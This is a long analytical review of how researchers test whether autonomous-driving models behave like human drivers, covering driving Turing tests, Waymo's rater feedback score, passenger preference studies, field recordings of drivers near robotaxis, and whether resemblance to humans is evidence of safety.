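In *Large Language Model based Interactive Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (2026), one person drives straight ahead in a simulator while another person or a language model turns left across their path. The first driver then guesses whether a person or the model was turning and rates their confidence from 1 to 5. The rating is meant to help distinguish drivers who recognised the system from those who guessed correctly by luck.

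In *Interactive Driving Turing Test With Think-Aloud Protocol*, Tang, Zillmann and colleagues (2026) had people explain their judgements while driving. They tested i4Driving, an EU project's driver model, which simulates traffic for safety tests and includes errors of perception and attention. Thirty participants met a pink vehicle in three motorway situations. It merged from a ramp beside them, overtook a lorry ahead of them, or had to swap lanes with them before the road divided. Either the model or a member of the research team drove the vehicle, but the participants believed a computer always did. They met each driver three times in each situation, then rated the vehicle from 1 to 7 for realism, predictability, safety and aggressiveness.

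Participants rated the model as less realistic and less predictable than the human driver in all three situations (p < 0.001 overall). The researchers turned the realism ratings into a Turing test by counting 1 to 3 as "model" and 5 to 7 as "human", and leaving out the 4s. By this count, 67.3% of the judgements were correct, and the researchers concluded that participants could not reliably tell the model from a human.

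However, the participants' accuracy of 67% was much better than chance. Guessing on 156 judgements would produce an accuracy above 60% less than 1% of the time, although the judgements were not fully independent because each person made several. The accuracy was also the same as for Woo and Ahn's rule-based model, the one that stood out as a machine, but this comparison is only approximate because the two experiments asked different questions. The result is better described as partial recognition than as a failure to distinguish.

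The published table of these judgements appears to have its axes swapped. As printed, it contains 108 ratings of the human driver, but 30 participants in three situations could give only 90. If the axes are switched back, participants judged the human driver realistic in 68 of 79 cases (86%) and the model in 40 of 77 (52%). Switching the axes does not change the accuracy.

The spoken comments help to explain the difference. On the ramp, 15 of the 30 participants remarked that the vehicle failed to merge and drove along the hard shoulder or vanished. This happened when a participant accelerated to block it. The model looks for a gap by following the vehicle ahead in the next lane and does not consider vehicles behind, and the software had no provision for a failed merge. A recording of everyday traffic in which every merge succeeds would not reveal this fault in how the model decides.

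Other complaints were more about the experiment than the model. Twenty-six participants said that the vehicle accelerated hard and broke the speed limit when catching up with the lorry, but the researchers had made it drive fast so that it would arrive in time. Eight noticed that it did not respond to their turn signal, which the simulator never sent to the model. The realism ratings reflect all of these problems, so they probably understate how human-like the model would seem in a better setup.

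### Effects on drivers who do not know they are being tested against a machine

Scarì and colleagues measured people's reactions as well as their opinions. Twenty drivers, in ten pairs, drove merging scenarios in virtual reality. They were told they would meet only their partner, but in half of the conditions an automated controller drove the other vehicle. The controller was a slightly modified version of an influential design that predicts how the human will respond to each of its possible actions.

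The outcomes of the merges looked fairly similar. Collisions occurred in about 1% of trials between people and 3% of trials with the controller. This difference was not statistically significant, but as with the video clips, that doesn't show the rates are equal, and a threefold increase would matter a great deal on a real road. Who merged in front differed significantly only when the participant was on the ramp (p = 0.024).

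Drivers nevertheless spent significantly longer looking at the other vehicle when the controller was driving it, which Scarì and colleagues interpret as a sign of higher workload. The drivers also reported feeling safe less often at the end of the merge. Afterwards, 13 of the 20 said cars of different colours had behaved differently, and several described the automated ones as unpredictable or aggressive. Five of these 13 responded by taking the initiative and seven by driving more cautiously.

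Participants may have noticed the differences more easily because each automated car had its own colour and the questionnaire asked about colours directly. The gaze measurements, which do not depend on the question about colours, suggest that a vehicle can match human drivers on who goes first and still require more attention from the people around it.

### Building a metric that agrees with people

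Ratings on a scale let people express doubt. In *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026), 51 people with a background in transport engineering or a related field rated the realism of 12 simulated encounters from 1 to 5. The analysis used ratings from 44 of these people. Each person rated videos from all three sources being compared, so a strict or lenient rater affected all three equally.

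Developers can't repeat such an experiment after every change to a model, so in 2023 researchers working with BMW's driver model for simulated traffic tried to build a score from trajectories and check it against people's ratings. Their method first searches drone recordings of German junctions without traffic lights for human drivers in a similar situation, such as approaching a junction where they have to give way. It then applies a series of pass-or-fail checks. Some detect collisions or road departures, others compare the distributions of speed, acceleration and jerk with the human ones, and the rest cover gaps and distances to other road users. The score is the weighted share of checks passed.

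To test the computed score, researchers had 23 people watch 12 abstract videos, four of real drivers and eight of the model, and rate one marked vehicle in each from "completely artificial" to "completely human-like". The videos' average ratings correlated with their computed scores at 0.62 (Spearman, p = 0.030). With only 12 videos, the 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.9, so the correlation could be very weak or strong.

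Participants could barely tell real drivers from the model. Their average score was 6.37, and answering "not sure" every time would have given exactly 6. A metric that matches their ratings therefore measures what people believe human driving looks like, which may not be how humans drive. For example, jerk peaked much higher in the model's driving than in the human recordings when the model switched between manoeuvres, but participants could not see these jolts in the videos. A metric based on their ratings would give jerk little weight, although a passenger might notice it at once.

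The score also depends heavily on its settings. With the original thresholds, real drivers scored significantly higher than the model at only one of two simulated junctions. The researchers then tightened the thresholds until real drivers scored higher, so the clear difference they found afterwards is not independent evidence that the metric works.

It was more useful for finding specific faults. The critical gap, roughly the gap that drivers are as likely to accept as refuse, was about 7 s for the human drivers and 10 s for the model, and larger critical gaps went with lower human-likeness ratings. The metric and the viewers' ratings both indicated a difference in decisions that the developers could correct.

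### Waymo's rater feedback score

Some researchers assess whether the driving is good rather than whether it looks human. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Waymo's rater feedback score for rare situations, such as a falling scooter or a flock of birds on the road. The dataset contains 4,021 segments of 20 s each, from situations that make up less than 0.03% of driving. Displacement error is especially unreliable in these situations because several responses may be reasonable and some of the recorded paths come from automated driving.

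For each situation, trained raters choose the moment when a decision becomes necessary. A prediction model generates up to 64 possible trajectories for the next 5 s, and software reduces them to a varied set, usually of fewer than 12. The raters select three, including at least one good one, and grade each from 0 to 10. They start at 10 and deduct 2 points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time and 1 point for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. They may deduct more when several faults occur together. A trajectory that reacts late and then brakes unnecessarily would normally get 10 − 2 − 1 = 7. The best of the three always gets at least 6.

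A computer scores new trajectories by comparing them with these three, at 3 s and at 5 s. Around each graded position is a rectangle called a trust region. At speeds of 11 m/s or more, it extends 4 m along the road and 1 m to each side at 3 s, and 7.2 m and 1.8 m at 5 s. At lower speeds it shrinks, to half that size below 1.4 m/s. If s is the raters' grade and r is the larger of the two distances, each divided by its limit, then:

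- Inside the region (r ≤ 1), the score is s.
- Outside the region (r > 1), the score is s × 0.1^(r − 1).

The planner receives its best score from the three trajectories, averaged over the two moments, with a minimum of 4. For example, after 3 s, a planner 4 m behind a trajectory graded 10 still gets 10 for that moment, while one 5 m behind gets 5.6.

This method penalises the dangerous halfway path that displacement error favoured in the earlier merge example. Suppose raters give 10 to a ramp vehicle that goes first at a steady 20 m/s and 8 to one that yields by braking at 3 m/s². A planner that follows either trajectory gets that trajectory's score. A planner that brakes at 1.5 m/s² is 6.75 m from both trajectories after 3 s and 18.75 m from both after 5 s. Its scores at those times are about 2.1 and 0.2, which are below the minimum of 4, so it gets 4.

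A sound manoeuvre that is not among the three graded ones gets 4, the same score as driving the wrong way. The planner's position between the two moments does not affect the score, and neither does a sideways difference of 1 m, although that difference could determine whether the vehicle clears a cyclist. The score also has the usual limits of an open-loop test.

### Rankings by rater score and by displacement error

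Xu and colleagues found only a mild relation between displacement error and rater score across 19 systems submitted to Waymo's benchmark. WayNet had one of the lowest displacement errors but a much lower rater score than most other systems, while HMVLM had a relatively high error and a rater score near the top.

Tang, You and colleagues (2026), in *HERMES*, provide newer results for five systems, including their own, on the benchmark's test set.

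| System | Rater feedback score | Rank | Average displacement error over 5 s | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HERMES | 7.39 | 1 | 3.31 m | 1 |
| Dream-VLA | 7.17 | 2 | 4.15 m | 5 |
| AutoVLA | 6.94 | 3 | 3.59 m | 2 |
| LightEMMA | 6.52 | 4 | 3.74 m | 3 |
| OpenEMMA | 6.32 | 5 | 4.11 m | 4 |

Raters placed Dream-VLA second of the five systems, but it came last by displacement error, and a developer choosing by that error would have rejected it. The other four systems rank in the same order on both measures, so leaving out Dream-VLA raises Spearman's correlation between the two rankings from 0.4 to 1.

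The comparison covers only some of the systems on the benchmark, and scores can depend on the version. AutoVLA has 6.94 here but 7.56 in Xu and colleagues' earlier results, where a system called Poutine reached 7.99. Poutine's developers used the rater score as the reward in one stage of training, while AutoVLA's used displacement error. Xu and colleagues see this as the main reason Poutine gained more from that stage. But training on a score makes it a less independent test, as with the realism score for simulated traffic.

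### Human-like driving and preferred driving

None of the five rating dimensions measures whether a person would have driven that way. A vehicle can be easy to mistake for a human driver and still be unpleasant to ride in, so preference and human-likeness scores need separate evidence.

Developers have often assumed that people want an automated car to drive as they do. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested this with 15 students in a simulator. The students first drove a test track. At a later session, they rode as passengers through some of the same tasks in four driving styles: their own, another student's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the steering so that the students would not recognise their own driving. They measured how defensive each style was from features such as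 the distance to the vehicle ahead and the speed in turns.

On average, participants preferred a more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012). They also tended to prefer the style they believed was theirs (the correlation in defensiveness was 0.86). But 46% to 67% of them, depending on the task, failed to identify their own style, and the correlation between their believed and actual styles was only 0.40. Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive.

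The preference for a more defensive style was significant in only two of the four tasks, and in one task participants on average chose a more aggressive style than their own. The overall test also treated each participant's choices on different tasks as independent, which overstates the evidence. Participants could choose only among the four styles on offer, so the study doesn't show what style they would ideally want.

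*Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), a later simulator study of how cars position themselves within the lane, supports the main findings. Only some participants preferred a style like their own, while most favoured a passive style that adapted to oncoming traffic. Participants again misidentified their own style, and generally rated their own style significantly lower than the passive one. Basu and colleagues measured mainly speeds and distances to other vehicles, so this is not an exact replication, but finding the same pattern in a different part of the driving task makes it more credible.

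Imitating average human drivers may not increase trust much either. Autonomous Vehicle International describes a trial in which 43 volunteers rode through a mock pedestrian area in a warehouse. Half rode in vehicles that drove as efficiently as a machine could, and half in vehicles that imitated average human driving. Trust differed only slightly between the groups, and the researchers suggested a blend of the two styles might work best.

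These are passengers' preferences, and other road users may want something else. In the merge, a passenger in the ramp vehicle might be glad that it waits for a larger gap, but a driver queuing behind it might not.

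## Recordings of automated vehicles among human drivers

Researchers can now watch how other drivers respond to automated vehicles in ordinary traffic. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Unlike log replay, recordings of such traffic show how an automated vehicle behaves when the people around it can react to it. They also show whether people treat it as they treat each other, which recordings of human drivers alone cannot show.

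The public recordings are a small and old sample of automated driving among human drivers. According to Zhang and colleagues, Waymo's Open Motion Dataset has contained the same 103,354 clips of 20 s each (about 574 hours) since 2021. Later releases added maps and sensor data but no new driving, so studies published in 2026 still mostly describe software from before 2021.

### Cut-ins ahead of Waymo's vehicle

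Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, used this dataset to test whether drivers leave less room when they cut in ahead of an automated vehicle. They selected 25,906 scenarios on highways and main roads. Their program counted a cut-in when the vehicle changing lanes met eight conditions:

- It travels at 2 m/s or more throughout the lane change.
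- It crosses from the next lane into the lane of the vehicle behind, called the target.
- It is within 25 m of the target when it crosses.
- The lane change lasts between 0.5 and 6 s.
- It ends up ahead of the target.
- Its sideways speed reaches at least 0.3 m/s.
- The dataset does not class it as parked or stationary.
- It finishes within 1.5 m of the centre of the target's lane.

The program found 706 cut-ins ahead of Waymo's vehicle and 3,172 ahead of human-driven vehicles within 75 m of it. The table gives the medians and the absolute value of Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation.

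| Measure | Ahead of Waymo's vehicle | Ahead of a human driver | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap to the target on entry | 7.58 m | 9.57 m | 0.22 |
| Smallest distance during the lane change | 12.10 m | 13.21 m | 0.20 |
| Time to collision | 10.22 s | 8.34 s | 0.07 |
| Speed of the vehicle cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h | 0.50 |
| That speed minus the target's speed | 6.9 km/h | 3.8 km/h | 0.43 |
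| Duration of the lane change | 0.60 s | 0.60 s | 0.03 |
| Speed the target loses in the next 2 s | 2.4 km/h | 1.4 km/h | 0.10 |

All the differences except the one in time to collision are statistically significant, but the difference in gaps is small. If one cut-in is picked at random from each group, the gap ahead of Waymo's vehicle is smaller about 57% of the time. Gaps under 10 m were more common ahead of Waymo's vehicle than ahead of human drivers (68.0% compared with 51.8%), but gaps under 5 m were less common (9.1% compared with 14.4%).

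Two of the measures look unreliable. The smallest distance during a lane change cannot exceed the gap on entry, because the lane change includes the moment of entry, yet in both groups the median smallest distance is several metres larger than the median gap. The median lane change lasts 0.60 s, barely above the program's minimum, whereas the researchers' detailed example takes 2.5 s. A car moving sideways at 1 m/s covers about a sixth of a lane in 0.6 s, so the program may be counting small sideways movements or only part of each manoeuvre. Someone would need to check a sample of the cut-ins by eye before relying on the exact figures.

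Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that drivers approach the automated vehicle at higher closing speeds because they expect it to make room. But a positive speed difference means that the vehicle cutting in is faster than the one behind it, so the gap is growing. The gap was not closing in 91.4% of the cut-ins ahead of Waymo's vehicle, so the researchers could calculate a time to collision for only 61. At the median values, the gap grows by 1.9 m/s ahead of Waymo's vehicle and by 1.1 m/s ahead of a human driver, so the two gaps are equal after about 2.3 s. A driver who is pulling away can cut in closer to the vehicle behind, whether it is automated or driven by a human.

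The researchers did check whether the target's speed explained the result. Among targets travelling at 40 to 65 km/h, the median gaps were still 7.51 m and 9.25 m. However, this check does not match the speed difference between the two vehicles, and several other differences remain:

- **Road.** The cut-ins ahead of Waymo's vehicle took place more often at highway speeds, while the others included more slow urban traffic.
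- **Position of the sensors.** Waymo's vehicle measures nearby cars better than a pair of cars 75 m away. Noisier tracks spread the measured gaps in both directions, which would fit the larger shares of human-driven targets with gaps under 5 m and over 10 m.
- **Room ahead.** Waymo's vehicle tends to keep a longer distance to the vehicle in front, which may allow cut-ins that a closely following human driver would have prevented.

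The study also includes only the gaps that drivers entered, not those they refused, so it can't provide an acceptance curve like the one described earlier. The result is a reason to investigate further, but it does not establish that drivers take advantage of automated vehicles.

### Following an automated vehicle

How people drive behind an automated vehicle also matters, because another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind in 48 of Waymo's 78 serious crashes between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*. Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah (2026), in *Calibration of car-following models of human driven vehicles interacting with automated vehicles*, cite a 2022 analysis of Waymo data in which people drove 2.23 s behind automated vehicles and 2.38 s behind other human drivers.

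*Beyond behavioural change* (Jiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) used recordings from Lyft's automated cars to test three explanations, other than greater trust, for why drivers keep a shorter headway behind automated vehicles than behind human-driven ones. Drivers may have followed the two kinds of vehicle under different conditions when the data were collected, automated vehicles may vary less in how they drive, or they may have a different driving style altogether. Each explanation accounted for part of the difference. A shorter headway therefore need not mean that drivers trust the automated vehicle more. Some may follow more closely because the vehicle ahead moves steadily, without noticing that it is automated.

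Experiments can separate the vehicle's appearance from its motion. In *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022) had one professional driver drive the same Toyota past 18 men on a Dutch road. On some runs, the Toyota had a fake laser scanner on its roof and a "Self-driving" sticker. Each participant waited in his own car and lowered his hand at the last moment when he would still have pulled out in front of the Toyota.

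Participants indicated significantly smaller gaps when the car looked automated (p = 0.001), although it approached at the same speed. They also left a shorter headway after overtaking it. When they followed it, half kept a longer headway than behind the ordinary-looking car and half kept a shorter one, and the overall difference was not significant.

Reading about the vehicle may also have influenced participants. In one group, the average gap fell from 8.82 to 7.59 s after a note praising the vehicle's safety. In another group, the gap barely changed after a note warning of its limitations (6.72 and 6.54 s). Everyone received their note before their last three runs with the apparently automated car, so practice may explain some of the fall. Lowering a hand is also much less risky than pulling out. Participants who had been shown how to recognise the automated car may also have guessed what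 the researchers expected.

Reddy and colleagues varied the lead vehicle's appearance and driving style in a simulator. Unlike Soni and colleagues, they found that people followed automated vehicles at shorter time headways, and also left less space when stopped behind them.

*Behavioral adaptation of drivers when driving among automated vehicles* (Aramrattana, Fu and Selpi, 2022) describes a simulator experiment in which more than 90% of participants drove significantly differently among automated vehicles, though not all in the same direction. Reddy and colleagues report that the average headway in that experiment rose from 3 to 3.5 s on the main motorway but fell from 2.3 to 1.3 s near on-ramps, where traffic was denser. The automated vehicles looked like any others, so participants could respond only to how the vehicles moved.

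An average can also change because people follow different vehicles. In *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), another simulator study, a higher share of automated trucks cut the proportion of following time that drivers spent at short gaps from 28.5% to 18.1%, mainly because drivers followed trucks more often. They did not detectably change how closely they followed each type of vehicle. A pooled comparison would make it look as though the same drivers had become more cautious.

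### How the automated vehicles themselves drive

Researchers can use the same recordings to compare automated vehicles with the human drivers around them. In *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues (2024) analysed about 2,600 conflicts at junctions where every approach has a stop sign. They used Waymo's recordings from six US cities and Lyft's from Palo Alto, California. The table shows the average time in seconds between the first vehicle leaving the conflict point and the second arriving there.

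| Who went second | Waymo, crossing | Waymo, merging | Lyft, crossing | Lyft, merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver, after a human driver | 4.08 | 3.97 | 4.68 | 4.62 |
| Human driver, after an automated vehicle | 3.83 | 3.43 | 3.85 | 3.33 |
| Automated vehicle, after a human driver | 5.33 | 4.73 | 7.35 | 7.08 |

When going second, Waymo's vehicles left 19% to 31% more time than human drivers did, and Lyft's left over 50% more. A single figure for all automated vehicles would hide this difference between companies.

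The choice of encounters could also have hidden it. Rahmani and colleagues included conflicts with a time difference of up to 10 s, because the 5 s limit in an earlier study would have excluded many merges where the automated vehicle waited. Lyft's crossing times had a mean of 7.35 s and a reported standard deviation of 1.30 s. If they are roughly normally distributed, a 5 s limit would have removed about 96% of them, and the few left would have looked much more like those of human drivers.

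Rahmani and colleagues also tracked lead time as the vehicles approached. With Lyft's vehicles, human drivers more often went first after the automated vehicle had been projected to arrive first, which suggests they were taking its turn. With Waymo's, lead times did not differ significantly between human drivers who went ahead of the automated vehicle and automated vehicles that went ahead of a human. The researchers conclude that Waymo's vehicles negotiate much as people do. However, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions at crossings was 0.13 for Waymo and 0.18 for Lyft, so the Waymo difference may not have been significant largely because the sample was smaller.

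Human drivers needed to brake harder when they took their turn after an automated vehicle than after another human. The peak deceleration they needed averaged 0.69 to 0.89 m/s², compared with 0.53 to 0.61 m/s². All of these values represent gentle braking. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that people misread what the automated vehicle was about to do, but the difference could also arise if the automated vehicle took its turn more assertively.

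The acceleration results are harder to use. Rahmani and colleagues say Lyft's vehicles set off more gently than human drivers, but their table lists a higher average acceleration at crossings for Lyft's vehicles (1.02 against 0.65 m/s²). They also smoothed out speed changes lasting less than about 2 s, so their data cannot support a meaningful comparison of jerk. The jerk figures from Elayan and Kontar described earlier have no human baseline, so these studies do not show whether automated vehicles' jerk on the road is human-like.

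Overhead cameras avoid one weakness of the Waymo and Lyft data, because they record automated and human-driven vehicles in the same way. *Consensus-Aware AV Behavior* (Elayan and Kontar, 2025) uses recordings of four junctions in Washington, D.C., made by 12 cameras and released in January 2025. The data contain 28 identifiers for automated vehicles, all turning left. These vehicles generally slowed earlier for pedestrians and cyclists than human drivers did, and kept a longer time to collision. They also left more distance to the vehicle ahead after the turn. But they were not more cautious in every respect, since they passed through the conflict point sooner after a pedestrian or cyclist had cleared it.

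Smooth driving may also have been harder for pedestrians to interpret. Elayan and Kontar found 23 cases in which a pedestrian hesitated near a turning vehicle, slowing and then speeding up again. Nine involved automated vehicles, and in several of those the vehicle kept a steady speed, whereas human drivers often slowed visibly near the stop line. The paper does not give the number of encounters without hesitation, so readers cannot tell whether automated vehicles caused hesitation more often than human drivers did.

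Other evidence mostly shows longer following distances. *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles* (2026) cites earlier field data in which highly automated vehicles kept larger headways and standstill gaps than human drivers. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), the Autoware software followed another vehicle in 120 controlled runs without a collision, but its median headway was 8.51 s, far above the test's 2.2 s threshold for a longer-than-normal headway. On a busy road, other drivers would probably keep moving into a space that large, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would cope there.

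### When people treat the vehicle differently

Similarity metrics usually compare a planner with human drivers who interacted with other human drivers. If people leave an automated vehicle less room than they leave each other, it will face a different mix of situations, and its totals will differ from those of human drivers even if it responds to each situation exactly as they would.

Suppose human drivers brake at 1.0 m/s² when someone cuts in less than 10 m ahead and at 0.2 m/s² when the gap is larger. With the shares of close cut-ins that Alhuraish and colleagues found, human drivers would brake at 0.518 × 1.0 + 0.482 × 0.2 = 0.61 m/s² on average. A planner that responds identically but faces more close cut-ins would average 0.680 × 1.0 + 0.320 × 0.2 = 0.74 m/s², so pooling all cut-ins would make it wrongly appear to brake harder than people. Comparing responses to cut-ins with similar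 gaps and speeds removes this error.

The human response may be the wrong one for an automated vehicle to copy. Suppose human drivers yield in 70% of encounters of a certain kind. Other road users hold back partly because drivers don't yield in the other 30%. If people believe that an automated vehicle will always yield, they may push ahead every time, and a vehicle that goes in 30% of encounters, as human drivers do, will meet someone who doesn't expect it to go. Always yielding avoids that conflict but confirms the belief. Alhuraish and colleagues cite a game-theoretic argument that other road users will then take every gap.

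A larger safety margin can have the same drawback. Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that planners allow at least 2 m of extra distance to vehicles that might cut in. This gives the planner more time to respond, but it may also lead to more cut-ins if the space ahead is part of what attracts drivers. They cannot tell from their data which effect would be larger, because they did not observe the same vehicle at different following distances.

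The human reference may also change as automated vehicles become more common. Reddy and colleagues describe a 2023 simulator study in which the median headway of human drivers was 2.09 s with no automated vehicles around them, 1.70 s when half the traffic was automated and 1.35 s when all of it was. The automated vehicles in that study kept short headways, so real traffic might change differently. Still, a planner matched to drivers in the first condition would keep a longer headway than drivers in the last condition did. Researchers reporting a human-likeness result therefore need to state where and when the human data were recorded, and how much of the traffic was automated.

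### Cause, rare events and new software

Road recordings capture decisions with real consequences, but they are much weaker evidence of why people made them. Researchers cannot randomly assign drivers to meet an automated vehicle, so encounters with automated and human-driven vehicles may also differ in road, speed and traffic. Researchers could better identify the cause by filming the same junctions from above while a company runs some of its automated vehicles with recognisable sensors and others with the sensors disguised. If drivers left less room only for the recognisable vehicles, appearance would be the likely reason.

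The samples are also too small to capture many dangerous events. Only about 64 of the 706 cut-ins ahead of Waymo's vehicle had a gap under 5 m. If one cut-in in 1,000 led to a serious conflict, a sample of 706 would have about a 50% chance of containing none. Rahmani and colleagues had no crashes in their data.

A software update can make even a good comparison out of date. In their green-light comparison, Zhang and colleagues also timed robotaxis setting off after a human-driven vehicle. In Phoenix in January 2023, all seven intervals were around 2 s, shorter than any of the 169 in Waymo's older dataset. They also used that dataset to model how speed and spacing change from one moment to the next as a vehicle brakes to a stop, and found that 5 of 38 stops in Phoenix were very unlikely under the model. Differences in city and recording method may also have contributed to these results, but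 a researcher who relied on the older recordings would have described the vehicles as slower to set off than they had become. Researchers would need to film the vehicles again after each major update to know whether their description still held.

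## Whether resemblance to human drivers is evidence of safety

A similarity result often serves as an implicit argument for safety. Written out, the argument has three steps:

1. Human driving is acceptably safe.
2. The system drives as humans do.
3. Therefore, the system is acceptably safe.

An automated vehicle's resemblance to human drivers is evidence of safety only if the recorded drivers are a good enough standard and the vehicle shares whatever keeps them out of crashes, and both conditions are doubtful.

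### Which human drivers set the standard

The average human crash rate includes crashes by drunk and distracted drivers as well as attentive ones. Suppose drivers are impaired or distracted for 5% of their miles and crash ten times as often per mile during those miles. If the attentive rate is 1, the average rate is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45. A system that matched the average would crash 45% more often than an attentive driver.

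Waymo, citing US government data, lists speeding, impairment and distraction among the top causes of fatal collisions. Recordings of ordinary traffic include people who speed, and a planner that imitates every driver in them will learn to speed too, unless its developers remove those examples.

A similarity score also counts every departure from the recorded driver as an error, even when the driver was at fault. Driessen, Siebinga and colleagues (2024), in *How AI from Automated Driving Systems Can Contribute to the Assessment*, instead used an automated system to assess a human driver. They wanted to distinguish hard braking caused by carelessness from hard braking caused by a surprising event. One of the researchers drove three short runs in a simulator, and Openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, processed the recordings afterwards.

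In one run, the driver approached two stationary buses and braked only at the last moment. Openpilot's desired speed dropped well before the driver's actual speed did. In another run, a bus came out from behind a wall, and both speeds dropped at about the same time. Openpilot and the driver disagreed more when the driver was at fault. If a developer had used the late-braking driver as the human reference, the earlier drop in Openpilot's desired speed would have lowered its similarity score.

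This was a demonstration with a single driver who acted out each style. Openpilot's plan also differed from what the calm driver did in the third run, because it planned to go faster on the empty road. A difference alone does not show which was better. The realism score for simulated traffic has the same weakness, since an imaginary driver lost points for never crashing.

### How few crashes the recordings contain

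The second step of the argument needs evidence that the system resembles people in the situations that lead to crashes. Waymo's motion dataset, used in many of the studies described earlier, contains about 574 hours of driving in 20-second segments, or about 14,400 miles at an average of 25 mph (40 km/h).

The table shows how many crashes a typical human driver would have over that distance. The crash rates are Waymo's estimates for people driving on similar streets in the cities where its robotaxis operate.

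| Type of crash | Human rate per million miles | Expected in 14,400 miles | Miles per expected crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.054 | 265,000 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.023 | 621,000 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.003 | 4.8 million |

With 0.054 expected injury crashes, there is about a 95% chance that the dataset contains none. The higher San Francisco rate (6.71) raises the expected number only to about 0.10.

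The sensors also track other vehicles. If 20 of them were moving at the same average speed throughout, they would add about 287,000 vehicle-miles, over which one vehicle would be expected to be involved in an injury crash. This calculation is rough because Waymo selected the segments, which Montali and colleagues describe as "mined", instead of sampling its driving at random. Even so, the dataset would have to be many times larger to compare how often people and planners crash.

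A planner could therefore match this dataset perfectly and still be dangerous. Suppose it drives exactly as people do, except that once every 50,000 miles it fails and injures someone. These failures alone would cause 20 injury crashes per million miles, more than five times the human rate. Yet there is a 75% chance that no failure would occur in 14,400 miles. If failures did occur at that rate, each lasting 5 s and changing the planner's acceleration by 8 m/s², they would add less than 0.00001 m/s² to the Wasserstein distance between the planner's accelerations and the human ones.

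Small differences that hardly matter in ordinary traffic can also determine whether a car crashes in an emergency. Suppose a car follows another at 20 m/s with a gap of 15 m, and the car in front brakes to a stop at 6 m/s². If the follower starts braking equally hard after 0.7 s, it stops 1 m behind the other car. If it starts after 0.8 s, it hits the other car at about 3.5 m/s (12 km/h). Few similarity metrics would detect this 0.1 s difference.

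Instead of crashes, researchers could compare events that often precede them, such as hard braking or a short time to collision. Driessen and colleagues cite studies in which measures based on acceleration predicted which drivers were more likely to crash. But those studies established the link for human drivers. A planner might brake hard more often than people because it detects hazards late, or because it brakes for harmless objects such as a plastic bag. The first fault would probably cause more crashes than the second, so researchers would have to establish the link again for each system.

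### Failures that a human driver would not have

A short sample of driving can be good evidence about a person. A British driving test takes about 40 minutes, but the examiner can learn something from it about how the candidate would handle situations that never arose. Candidates who merge competently can almost certainly also recognise an overturned lorry or understand a police officer's hand signal, because they learned to see and understand the world long before they learned to drive.

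A planner may have learned to merge without any of those abilities, so the same sample supports a much weaker conclusion about it. In several results described earlier, a model did well in one respect and failed in another. The driver model that Siebinga and colleagues fitted to safe human lane changes crashed or left the road in 41.7% of cases when it controlled the car itself. After Tang and colleagues trained a vision-language model on recorded driving, it matched human decisions more often but chose acceptable responses to rare objects less often. The i4Driving model could merge but failed when a participant blocked it.

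Developers can look for such failures by testing unusual situations directly, but they cannot rule them out by adding more ordinary traffic to a similarity test. The zero violations that Huang and colleagues reported do not rule them out either, because their model never controlled a car.

### How resemblance can still contribute to safety

Resemblance matters for safety when other people rely on it. A driver waiting to turn left judges from an approaching car's speed and position whether it will yield. If an automated vehicle slows where a human driver would slow only to yield, the waiting driver may pull out. If the vehicle slowed for another reason and then accelerates, it could cause a crash even if its own plan was sensible.

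Other road users rely on cues such as when a vehicle starts to slow down and where it stops, which is a reason for automated vehicles to match human drivers in these respects. That reason doesn't extend to human speeding or inattention, or to human reaction times when the system can react sooner. The best evidence would come from measuring how often other drivers misjudge the vehicle, brake suddenly or have to take evasive action, as Scarì and colleagues began to do in their simulator.

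The second use is in testing, where the simulated traffic has to behave like human drivers but the planner being tested does not have to. Montali and colleagues describe running a planner through many randomly varied simulations to estimate how often it fails. If the simulated drivers always make room, the planner will appear safer than it is. If they never do, developers may reject a good planner or make it so cautious that it cannot merge.

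*The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey, points out that a driver model can produce human-like trajectories without accounting for interaction. Realistic paths are therefore not enough for assessing safety. The survey also calls for models that represent how people understand a situation, so that simulated drivers can make human errors.

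### What a simulation needs besides a similarity score

Regulators already require manufacturers to demonstrate separately that their simulations are credible. An annex to UN Regulation 171 (EUR-Lex), which covers driver-assistance systems, sets out principles for assessing the software used in virtual tests. The new UN rules for automated driving go further and require manufacturers to show that simulation, track tests and road tests are all credible, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

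Suppose a developer wants to use simulation to estimate how often a planner will collide when it merges ahead of another vehicle. In a certain tight situation, 98% of drivers brake in time in real traffic, compared with 99% in the simulation. This one-point difference would hardly affect a typical similarity score. But the real collision rate in that situation is 2% and the simulated rate is 1%, so the simulation underestimates the collision rate by half.

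The largest tolerable error depends on the intended use, as it does with driver models. An error of this kind may not matter when a developer only wants to find out which of two planners merges more smoothly. But to show that collisions are rare enough, the developer needs to compare simulated and real responses in tight merges specifically, using encounters that were not used to build the simulation.

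That comparison needs a lot of data. If 2 of 100 real drivers fail to brake in time, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.2% to 7%. The developer should carry this uncertainty through to the final result. A planner should not count as passing if it passes only when the simulated drivers' failure rate is at the favourable end of that range.

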